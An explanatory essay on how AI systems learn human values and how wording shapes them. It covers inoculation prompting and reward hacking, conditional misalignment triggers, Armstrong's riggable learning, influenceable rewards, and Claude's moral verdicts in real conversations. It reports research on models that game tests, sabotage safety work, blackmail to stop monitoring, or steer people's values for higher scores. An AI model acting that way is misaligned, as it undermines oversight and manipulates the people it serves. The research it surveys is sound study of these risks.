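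Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, and the outcomes match except in an exact tie, which the second version leaves out. But the second version doesn't explicitly state that choosing A is safe, and only the first says that every living human is voting. As in the disease problem, part of the effect may come from what each description omits. Either way, if a developer replaced human labellers with models, the labels would still depend on how the developer had written the question.

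### Calling an exploit acceptable

The closest parallel to the "cheating" label in machine learning comes from programming tests. Developers often reward a model for writing code that passes a set of tests, but a model can pass flawed tests without solving the problem. It may learn to write the expected answers directly into the code, or to end the program before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as helping malicious users or undermining oversight, a pattern known as emergent misalignment.

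In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack flawed coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour didn't follow (summarised in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). Adding such an instruction is called inoculation prompting, and it was the most reliable remedy the team tried.

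Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They deliberately made the tests for 103 coding problems wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at two ways of getting past the tests, and the training rewarded the model for passing. Some runs added an inoculating instruction, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." They then combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. Two came from invented office scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the rules.

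Models that learned to hack without the instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly worse than models that never learned to hack. Models that learned to hack with the instruction scored about the same as those that never learned. Both groups that hacked had the same reward and coding problems, and differed only in how the behaviour was described to them.

The researchers then tried to teach the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. This succeeded by the usual checks. The model described reward hacking favourably, maintained that view under hostile questioning, and approved of its own hacks. But after the same training on the flawed tests without the inoculating instruction, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had never seen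 the documents.

This result is awkward for the idea that a value is whatever someone will defend. The model kept its stated view when challenged, which resembles part of the defence test for a person's values, but that view didn't determine how later training generalised. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents were too weak to break a link between hacking and bad character that the model had absorbed from far more text. They support this by showing that similar documents could create a new link, between hacking and judging acts by their consequences. They used only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might break the original link.

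### Why the instruction might work

Like the learner described at the start, a language model changes most when it is trained on answers to which it gave a low probability. If an instruction to hack already makes a hacked solution likely, training on that solution changes the model little. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*: the model doesn't have to start behaving this way everywhere, because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour.

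In one harmless example, a model trained on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters learned both habits. When the training prompts also included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals. The content of the instruction matters. For models trained on insecure code, a similar-looking instruction that didn't describe the unwanted behaviour gave no protection.

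In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on coding solutions that all cheated by writing the expected answer into the code. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to write code that works only on the given test made the model cheat less once the instruction was removed. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model also solved more problems correctly than before training. In four other comparisons, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to reduce it more afterwards.

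The small coding model fits the explanation less well, because the instructions protected it even though none of them had made it cheat before training. Tiny changes in wording could also matter. In a test on flattery, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

If the explanation is right, developers who train a model to learn people's values might get it to tie the student's refusal to the word "cheating" by including the adviser's word in the training text. Without that word, the model would be more likely to treat the refusal as the student's general view of the software. None of these studies tested this with people's moral verdicts, and the approach would still not show what the student thinks when nobody has named the practice.

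These findings concern a model's values, or at least its habits, and do not show what happens in a person. The model produced the hack repeatedly while training adjusted its weights, and the researchers then removed the instruction, whereas the student hears one word from one adviser and may remember it for weeks. The comparison could even mislead, since a permissive word may do harm in people. Participants who set a slider between "accuracy" and "profit" asked for more false reports than those whose slider mentioned cheating, and nobody checked whether the milder word made them more honest elsewhere.

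### What the inoculated model still does

Inoculation doesn't always help. Jose and Stastny mention an outside replication of the Anthropic work that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

A more serious problem is that the bad behaviour may only be hidden. Earlier research found that models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned, unless the user in the training examples asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but gave them 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

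An instruction can trigger a trained behaviour even when it forbids that behaviour. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the training instruction they nearly always did, and some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar effect with an invented marker word. Saying that the marker did not apply often still triggered the misbehaviour, though this varied a lot between training runs.

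The problem may be smaller when a model learns from its own attempts, as in the training Anthropic used. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself instead of another model, misaligned replies under the exact training instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and they disappeared under a harmless variant of the instruction and under one with the opposite meaning. The same change didn't help every model they tried.

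So a model can respond to the words of an instruction and partly miss their meaning, much as the models in the *Deep Value Benchmark* followed the surface features of a user's choices. A developer who relabels a behaviour during training would have to test the finished model with the label, with the label negated, and with harmless sentences that resemble it, because most of these models would have passed a test that used only ordinary questions.

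## Learning a person's values or shaping them

In the cases so far, an adviser or developer chose the words and the AI learned from the result. When an AI talks to the student, it chooses the words itself, so it helps produce the value it is supposed to learn.

An influenceable learning process is a way of learning values in which the learner's actions can change the result. For example, an AI that asks a student for a verdict may change that verdict by how it asks, whereas an AI that looks up the exam regulations can't change them by reading them.

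### What a word is worth to the AI

Suppose the AI will help the student revise, and its score measures how well it serves whatever view of the software the student expresses. If the student approves, the AI can run the software, which is easy, and it scores 10. If the student disapproves, it has to help in slower ways and scores 6. If p is the chance of approval, then:

expected score = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

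| How the AI asks | Chance that the student approves | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| In neutral words | 50% | 8.0 |
| Calling it "optimising" | 80% | 9.2 |
| Calling it "cheating" | 20% | 6.8 |

An AI that maximises the reward it ends up learning will therefore say "optimising". It can do this without intending to deceive anyone or saying anything false, because it only has to have learned which wording tends to come before a better score.

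The AI steers towards whichever value is easier to satisfy, whether or not the word it uses is flattering. If the software were awkward to run and the two scores were swapped, the same calculation would make the AI say "cheating". It would choose "optimising" even if the word raised approval only from 50% to 55%, because the expected score would still rise from 8 to 8.2.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an AI could exploit this. It could put certain questions to certain people, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous language or ask leading questions. If it had to generalise from simple cases, it could ask about whichever case supports the conclusion it prefers. For example, many people would pull a lever that diverts a train onto one person but would not push someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. In more extreme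 cases, the AI could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

Sometimes the AI does best by not asking. Armstrong imagines an AI that gives a 50% chance each to two possible goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point if that goal is the right one. Without asking, it would cause three deaths and expect 1.5 points. If it thinks both answers are equally likely, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 points, so it asks. But if it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1 point, less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so it doesn't ask.

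This AI can predict what it would learn without having learned it, which breaks Armstrong's rule of "conservation of expected ethics". Under this rule, an AI that can foresee which way its values will move on average should already have moved them. In the exam example, the chance of learning that the student approves would have to be the same whichever word the AI used, but the chances are 50%, 80% and 20%.

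The rule must be stronger to cover remarks that mix facts with values. If the AI expects to hear that "the right goal is the harder one", it has a reason to avoid the conversation even though cake and death remain equally likely. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the AI might learn. But Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this requirement, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

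### When asking counts as learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, separate two conditions that a learning process might meet. A process is unriggable if nothing the AI does can change the reward function it expects to learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if it works by finding out facts about the world that fix the reward function. Leaving out some of their notation, an uninfluenceable process follows this rule:

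P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

R is a reward function, h is the record of everything the AI has done and observed, and μ is a possible world. The sum runs over all possible worlds. The AI uses its record to judge which world it is in, and the world determines which reward function is right.

The running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent says. A child who has learned to want banking gets 10 points for becoming a banker, while a child who has learned to want medicine gets 1 point for becoming a doctor. The child always adopts the first answer, but whether this counts as learning depends on the parents.

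If the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. The child would even accept a 1-point penalty for asking the mother, because that still leaves 9 points, compared with 1 for asking the father.

Suppose instead that each parent is independently equally likely to give either answer. The chance of "banker" is then 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on which parent the child chooses to ask, not only on facts about the world.

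Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI can change this goal so that it will want the other side to win. The chance that it will want white to win is 50% with or without the change, but the AI makes the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A question so confusing that every student answered it backwards would have a similar effect. Half the students might still say they approve of the software, but they would be the ones who actually disapprove of it.

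### The two guards

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the 2020 paper, uses an old puzzle to show how misleading appearances can be. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. There are two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. *Learning and manipulating learning* compares three procedures:

1. Ask one of the guards at random, immediately, and treat the answer as true.
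2. Investigate until it is certain which guard is truthful, then ask that guard and treat the answer as true.
3. Write "cake" or "death" on the ground, and treat that as true.

Writing the answer itself is obviously not learning. Surprisingly, asking at random is proper learning, and the careful investigation is not.

While investigating, the AI may become nearly sure that the red guard is truthful and will say "cake". If death is easier to bring about, the AI can walk away before it is certain to avoid accepting that answer. A powerful AI could also use the time to force the guard to say "death". An AI that immediately asks a randomly chosen guard can do neither. It may ask the liar and end up with the wrong goal, but it still learns a fact about the world, namely what that guard says.

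The student is in a similar position to the guards. An AI that finds out which wording brings out the student's considered view, and accepts an answer only under that wording, would also learn how the student replies to each wording. It could then stop or continue depending on which reply suited it, even though the procedure sounds responsible. An AI that immediately asks one question, in words someone else fixed beforehand, can't do this. It learns only how the student responds to those words, although they might include "cheating".

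### Making the AI indifferent

Armstrong's remedy of 2015 leaves the AI able to influence the student but removes the profit. When the AI switches from pursuing a value u to pursuing a value v, it starts to count its score differently:

score = v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

The first term is what the AI achieves, measured by the new value. The formula then subtracts what the AI expected to achieve by that measure, and adds what it would have expected to achieve, measured by the old value, if the switch had not happened. To define "no switch", Armstrong sends the instruction to switch through a device that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

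Suppose the AI would have expected 7 points under its old value. If the student approves of the software, the AI expects 10 − 10 + 7 = 7. If the student disapproves, it expects 6 − 6 + 7 = 7. The AI now expects 7 points whichever wording it uses, so "optimising" no longer has an advantage. The AI will still work hard after the switch, because the adjustments are fixed by then and it keeps any extra points it earns.

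Indifference also has drawbacks. An indifferent AI has no reason to avoid a manipulative word, even though it has no reason to prefer one. An AI that currently valued short conversations would use "optimising" if the word made the conversation slightly shorter. An indifferent AI also has no incentive to find out what the student thinks. Armstrong says that a designer could add this incentive, which would make the AI less than perfectly indifferent, but by an amount the designer could estimate.

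The AI also disregards whatever it may come to value later. Armstrong accepts that it would sacrifice any amount of what it will value in future for a tiny gain in what it values now. For example, an AI that currently wants to save disk space might delete lecture notes that the student would need after refusing the software. The AI might also fail to protect the mechanism that updates its values, or it might build other agents without one.

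### Learning what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to make the answer something the AI can't influence. Suppose the AI is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write, an hour from now, on a paper in an envelope. The AI could write on the paper itself. It would gain nothing by this if the instruction instead referred to what somebody would have written had nobody turned the AI on, because the AI's own message isn't evidence of that.

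They tested this with simulated agents in a small grid. Money lay one step away in one direction and a stethoscope one step away in the other, and each agent could visit either parent to learn which to collect. An agent lost 0.1 points for each step. The counterfactual agent's goal was to collect whatever the mother would tell it to if it went straight to her, and the researchers treated that as the correct goal for both agents.

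| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Score by its own count | Score by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Visit nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

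In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes steps asking a question whose answer it could predict, because only hearing the answer gives it the goal it wants. In the second, it avoids the question because it counts the money as half right as long as it hasn't asked.

The remedy requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including definitions of "asking" and "parent" that are precise enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, since developers often put people in the loop so that they can correct the AI.

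It also requires the imagined situation, in which nobody turned the AI on, to contain the answer. In that situation, the student might have met the adviser who says "cheating", the one who says "optimising", or neither. A coin toss could have decided which, and the AI would then treat the result of the toss as the student's value. If the designers instead choose a neutral question as the default, half of such students approve and half don't, perhaps for no lasting reason. The process would still be uninfluenceable, meaning that the AI has no control over the answer, even though the answer could be arbitrary.

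Methods such as inverse reinforcement learning treat a person's values as fixed before the AI arrives. This assumption is plausible for the student's wish to pass the exam, but less plausible for the student's verdict on unfamiliar software. If the student forms that verdict only by thinking about the software, then whoever decides when the student thinks about it, and in what words, helps to create the value.

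Making the AI's goal unchangeable doesn't protect the student's mind either. A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that is always rewarded according to how much its human teacher smiles. Nothing can change this reward function, so the learning process passes the test, but the AI has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Similarly, an AI could have a permanent goal of getting the student to approve of its advice, and would call a choice "optimising" to get that approval.

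### Which version of the person to serve

If a conversation can change what the student values, the AI's designers have to decide whether to go by the student's judgement before or after the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight ways of deciding this. In its model, a person has different reward functions at different times, and the AI's actions can affect which one comes next.

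In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates it at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because his later positive ratings outweigh his first negative one. An AI that goes by Bob's initial ratings would not show him the theories. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same AI would keep him one, and would draw him back in if he began to have doubts.

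The exam example can show how the eight objectives differ. Suppose a student will sit ten exams and rates using the software at −4 per exam. If the AI recommends it once as "optimising", the student uses it for all ten exams and rates each use after the first at +4. Revising without it always rates 0, and the student's view would not have changed without the AI. Scoring each use by the student's view at the time gives a total of −4 + 9 × 4 = 32. Scoring all ten uses by the student's final view gives 40, and by the initial view −40.

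| Objective | Would the AI convert this student? | Weakness that Carroll and colleagues identify |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings at the time | Yes | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final view | Yes | Ignores what the person thought before the influence |
| Initial view | No | Can lock in early values, or make the person's later self miserable |
| View the person would have had without the AI | No | Gives up on helping people improve on that view, and can still reward influence |
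| Ratings at the time, with no influence allowed | No | May leave the AI able to do little or nothing |
| Immediate rating only | No | Can still reward influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| One view chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make the choice |
| No version of the person worse off than without the AI | No | Often permits only inaction |

Most of the objectives give a cautious answer here, but each fails in some other case. An AI that serves a person's initial view might push an aspiring poet into a life of writing that the poet comes to hate. The last objective, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows influence if every version of the person would accept the result, and then rules out any plan that could be improved for one version without making another worse off. In the conspiracy example, the only plan that passes is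 to do nothing.

They conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious AI or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their examples are simple and their eight objectives aren't the only possible ones, so they haven't proved that every objective must fail. But they assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how each would arise, whereas a real AI would have the harder problem of learning these.

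Carroll and colleagues also notice that changing the story in such examples, while keeping the numbers the same, can make the influence seem desirable. A teacher who gets a bored pupil to love chemistry has changed a low rating into a high one, much as the AI did with Bob, but few people would object. A description can therefore sway researchers who judge an AI's influence by intuition, just as it can sway the student.

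### How far AI suggestions move opinions

Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of language models to the objective based on a person's final view, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A model may then get higher ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. How much its ratings can rise this way depends on how easily people's judgements can be swayed.

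Some of the best evidence comes from people who wrote about social issues, such as the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, while an AI offered to complete their sentences. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) gave 2,582 people suggestions that favoured one side. In two experiments, the opinions people expressed in their writing and in a later survey moved towards the AI's position, and most people were unaware of the bias. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026.

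Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions also affected opinions more than ready-written arguments did.

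The survey measured stated attitudes, which combine values with beliefs. Someone who reads a suggestion that executions deter murder may come to favour the death penalty because they now believe this. Ready-written arguments had a weaker effect, which suggests that new information isn't the whole explanation. People may have taken what they wrote as evidence of what they thought, as Strandberg and colleagues proposed for people who defended answers they had never given. That wouldn't easily explain a shift among people who rejected the suggestions, though just seeing one side's points may have kept those points in their minds.

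A survey after the task also doesn't show whether the new attitude would pass the earlier tests of a lasting value. When the team reported a previous version of the experiment, co-author Mor Naaman said that writing with the AI "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that the researchers were then looking into how long the effects last.

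People also defer to an AI on simpler questions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's verdict. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. This is a large effect on answers, and perhaps on beliefs, but it is little evidence of a change in values. A person who thinks the AI reads faces well has a reason to follow it, and would still want to get the answer right.

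Neither experiment tested a moral label by itself. The writing assistant supplied whole phrases and arguments, and the other AI gave a verdict on what people saw.

### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Many people ask an AI for moral judgements unprompted. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which occurs when a user hands moral judgements over to the AI, so that its values could replace the user's own. Severe cases, in which users did this systematically, made up about 1 in 2,100 conversations, according to *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's summary of the research. That is around 700 conversations in the sample.

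Judgements of character were the most common form. In some long conversations about relationships, Claude called users' partners "toxic", "gaslighting" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do. Like "cheating", these words describe and condemn at once. Users nearly always asked for these judgements, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disputed them. An AI can therefore supply a moral label without steering the conversation towards one.

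These figures measure how much people relied on the AI's judgement, not whether their values changed. Another Claude model rated the transcripts, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard for a four-level scale. The researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgement in the main sample. But they could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and people whose values have changed may not regret the change.

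A developer who trains an AI by rewarding only immediate approval could reinforce verdicts that some users later regret. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average where the text suggested, often through the user's expressions of regret, that someone's value judgement really had been distorted. The data don't show that the verdicts caused the high ratings, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

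Sharma and colleagues also tested the incentive more directly. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each, and used a standard reward model to select the best. The selected responses were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as the responses in general, so at least on these invented prompts, the reward model neither strongly favoured the problem nor corrected it.

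The study's definition of distortion depends on users having their own values for the AI to displace. Sharma and colleagues have in mind deep principles that guide a person across many situations. A user may have such principles about loyalty and respect but no view on whether a partner who checks their phone is "controlling" or "worried". If Claude supplies one of those words and the user adopts it, the definition doesn't settle whether Claude has distorted the user's judgement or helped the user form one.

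## Which changes of description a learner should accept

A word that someone else supplies can improve a person's judgement. In the early 1970s, Carmita Wood left her job in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University after persistent sexual advances from a professor. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could only say that she had left for personal reasons. The office refused her claim, and her appeal failed. In 1975 she turned to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist discussion group. Every woman in the group had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about the behaviour, needed a name for it to use in the advertising, and chose "sexual harassment".

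The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, says that Wood found the behaviour upsetting, intimidating and demeaning, but knew that these words didn't capture it and didn't have the concept she needed. Fricker calls this a hermeneutical injustice: some groups have less say than others in shaping shared concepts, so their members are more likely to have experiences they can't explain to an employer, a jury or even themselves.

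An AI trained on the benefit office's records would have learned that Wood left for personal reasons. Suppose it later asked women whether an employee could fairly complain about such a professor. In this invented example, 30% say yes when he "pays her a lot of attention", but 90% say yes when he "sexually harasses" her. Pooling equal numbers of answers to each wording gives 60%. The cautious rule that drops any ranking a frame can reverse leaves the question open. If the designers treat the newer term as a source of bias, the AI goes back to 30%. All three methods protect the AI from manipulation by discarding what the women had worked out.

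*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar problem about the rejection of slavery. A record of preferences before and after makes the rejection look like an arbitrary change of taste, because it omits the moral principles that support the change.

In Wood's case, the word was only part of what changed the women's view. They also compared experiences, and learning that the same thing had happened to everyone in the room is a change of belief. But each woman already knew the facts of her own case. The word let them treat separate incidents as one kind of wrong and explain it to people who hadn't been at the meeting.

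### Four standards and where they fail

If a learner should accept some changes of description and resist others, it needs a way to tell them apart. Four standards seem reasonable:

1. Accuracy: the new description is true of the act.
2. Endorsement: the person would approve of the change on reflection.
3. Survival: the effect remains after the person has heard the rival description.
4. Disinterest: the describer doesn't gain from the change.

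| Description | Accurate | Endorsed | Survives its rival | Describer has nothing to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sexual harassment", from Wood's group | Yes, once the term had a meaning | Yes | Yes, in the long run | No |
| "Cheating", from an adviser with no stake | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| "Optimising", from an adviser the software company pays | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |

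Accuracy is hard to check when a term is new. The professor's defenders could have called his behaviour "flirting", and nobody could have cited ordinary usage to show that "sexual harassment" was more accurate, because the term had no ordinary usage yet. Accuracy is also too weak a standard. A student who steals the exam paper is optimising their marks, so "optimising" would count as an accurate description of the theft.

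Whether a person endorses a new description depends a lot on when they reflect on it. Wendy Sanford, an American, first heard about postnatal depression at a women's meeting in the late 1960s. Within 45 minutes she realised that what she and her husband had blamed her for was not a personal failing. She clearly endorsed the new description afterwards, but the day before, she might have said that to stop blaming herself would be making excuses. However, a learner that relies on approval after the change would also have to accept Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories.

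Edelman and colleagues want to separate people who reconsider what is important from people who drift under pressure or manipulation. Telling people how the change came about would help tell the two apart. A student who learns that the software company paid the adviser may take back their approval, while Sanford had nothing like that to discover. This isn't enough, because people in the choice-blindness experiments gave sincere reasons for opinions they had never expressed, and someone who approves of a change after reflection could be doing the same.

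There is better evidence on whether framing effects survive exposure to other wordings. In experiments published in 2004, the political scientist James Druckman gave people several framing problems, including a version of the disease problem. Some people answered after reading one wording. Others also read the opposite wording, or discussed the problem in a group, before answering. The framing effect largely disappeared among people who had read both wordings, and in groups whose members had started from different ones. Discussion reduced the effect less when everyone in the group had read the same wording.

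An AI could use this by having students hear both words before it learns from their answers. In the earlier example, the two words produced acceptance rates 60 points apart. Suppose that once everyone has heard both words, the gap between students who heard "cheating" first and those who heard "optimising" first shrinks to 10 points. Then most of the effect came from hearing only one side. But Druckman's wordings were logically equivalent, and the effect of an accusation may be harder to cancel than the effect of a switch from lives saved to lives lost.

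A frame may also survive competition because it is stronger, even if it is not better. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Druckman and Dennis Chong studied competing frames on two issues, the management of urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The effects depended more on the qualities of the frames than on how often people encountered them. A frame can be strong because it is frightening or easy to remember. "Cheating" could beat "optimising" for that reason even if the software is harmless, and a new term could lose to a familiar excuse. If an AI had tested "sexual harassment" against "flirting" in 1975 and gone by the result, it might well have rejected "sexual harassment".

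Wood's case is a counterexample to the rule that a learner should accept new descriptions only from disinterested people. She wanted her benefit and the other women wanted the same behaviour to stop, so they all stood to gain from the new description. Fricker points out that groups with more social power tend to contribute more than their share of common concepts. People who are well served by the existing words don't need to propose new ones. A rule against interested describers would therefore exclude the women but not the professor, who benefited from a vocabulary he hadn't had to invent. It seems better to apply the other checks more strictly when a describer has an interest. This matters most when the describer is the AI itself, because it can earn a higher score through its choice of words.

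### Armstrong's proposal

In a research plan from 2019, Armstrong takes another route. Instead of judging descriptions one at a time, an AI would collect a great many small judgements from a person and combine them, so that no single wording counts for much. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The AI asks short hypothetical questions, or works out how the person would answer them. Armstrong calls these "one-step hypotheticals". They should disturb the person as little as possible and not put them in an unusual state of mind.
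2. From each answer the AI extracts a partial preference, a comparison the person makes in their head between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. It also estimates a weight, meaning how strongly the person feels.
3. It groups partial preferences that involve similar concepts and extends each group to situations nobody has asked about.
4. It uses the person's meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights. Someone who wishes they were more generous would have their generous preferences count for more.
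5. It adds up the weighted preferences to get a single utility function, which scores every possible outcome.

According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic critique, the AI combines preferences by settling the highest meta-preferences first, then updating its procedure before moving to the level below.

The questions have to be short because a long conversation can create new preferences when a person's values are underdefined and manipulable. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because people's concepts may not apply to them.

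The plan avoids the proof that behaviour can't reveal what someone wants, because it defines preferences by what happens in a person's thinking. Armstrong acknowledges that this definition is a normative assumption. It also leaves the AI with the practical problem of finding out which patterns in a brain stand for "I" or "rich". Armstrong expected the AI to do this by checking how well those patterns predict things in the world, and thought the whole approach had a 10% chance, or a little more, of leading to a safe AI.

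Suppose the AI asks the student each question in several wordings and records the average weight and the standard deviation. The question about the software itself gets +6 when the AI says "optimising", +6 when it says "revising efficiently" and −6 when it says "cheating", so the average is +2 and the standard deviation is about 5.7.

| Partial preference, other things equal | Favours | Average weight | Spread | Weight minus spread |
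|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher marks rather than lower | Software | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| A free evening rather than a working one | Software | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No unfair advantage rather than one | No software | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Learning more of the subject rather than less | No software | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Using the software rather than not | Software | 2 | 5.7 | 0 |

Adding up the average weights gives 5 + 2 + 2 − 4 − 2 = +3 in favour of the software. Suppose the student has a meta-preference that shaky answers should count for less, so the AI reduces the size of each weight by its spread, stopping at zero. The weight of the direct verdict on the software falls to zero, because that verdict depended almost entirely on the wording. The new total is 4 + 1 − 3 − 1 = +1.

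Suppose the student would also like to be someone who cares more about fairness. If that wish has a weight of 2, the weight on fairness rises from 3 to 5, and the total falls to −1. The AI now advises against the software. The word the adviser uses does not directly affect this result, but a mild meta-preference is enough to reverse the AI's advice. People have thought even less about their meta-preferences.

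The student may also want not to be a cheat, regardless of the effect on anyone's marks. Armstrong calls this an identity preference and suggests that adding scores may be the wrong way to combine such preferences. Suppose one life scores 8 for success and 2 for self-respect, and another scores 5 for each. The sums are equal, but if the AI judges each life by its lower score, the second ranks higher, with 5 against 2, because success can't make up for lost self-respect. Armstrong proposes a smoothed version of this minimum.

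These sums all assume that the software gives the student an unfair advantage. If it only half counts as one, fairness contributes 2.5 instead of 5, and the total goes back up to +1.5. The procedure removes the word "cheating" from the question about the software, but the AI still has to decide how far "unfair" applies.

### The sorting robot and the purple cube

Armstrong explores this problem with an imaginary robot that takes objects from a conveyor belt and sorts them into bins. Blue eggs, called bleggs, go in one bin and red cubes, called rubes, go in another. Then purple cubes and purple eggs arrive. Armstrong sees three obvious ways to extend the robot's preferences:

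- It ignores purple objects. This needs a sharp boundary somewhere between a slightly purple rube and a slightly red purple cube.
- It treats an object as a rube to the extent that it resembles one, so an object that is half a rube earns half the reward in the rube bin.
- It uses two more bins, one for purple cubes and one for purple eggs.

Armstrong says the best option depends on how the learning software extends concepts, on the designers' default choices, or on the robot's own meta-preferences. The student's software, like a purple cube, doesn't clearly fit an existing category. The AI could decide that the student's values don't cover it, count it as half cheating, or create a new category for tools that predict exams. Wood's group created a new category instead of arguing over how far the professor's behaviour resembled flirting or assault.

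A purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty flat faces, is harder still to classify. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, so the robot can't use colour, its strongest association, to decide. Its shape is nearly round, like an egg, but has edges, like a cube. If the robot's next strongest association is the sharpness of edges, perhaps because it has sensitive fingers, the icosahedron is closer to a rube. Another robot could reasonably decide the opposite.

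Two students could differ in the same way. Both associate cheating most strongly with knowing the questions in advance, and using the software partly fits that description. If one then thinks of lying and the other of help that classmates don't have, using the software will seem like cheating only to the second, since nobody has lied. They may disagree about this even if they care equally about honesty and fairness.

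Armstrong also imagines a belt full of shapes that float, glow or change form, and a button that stops them from arriving. A robot would have no reason to press the button if it lost nothing by ignoring the shapes, but it might if it lost points for every rube left on the belt, because some of the shapes could count as rubes. The student's equivalent of pressing the button might be emailing the examiners to ask for a ruling on the software before anyone uses it. That would make a new category unnecessary, at least for this exam.

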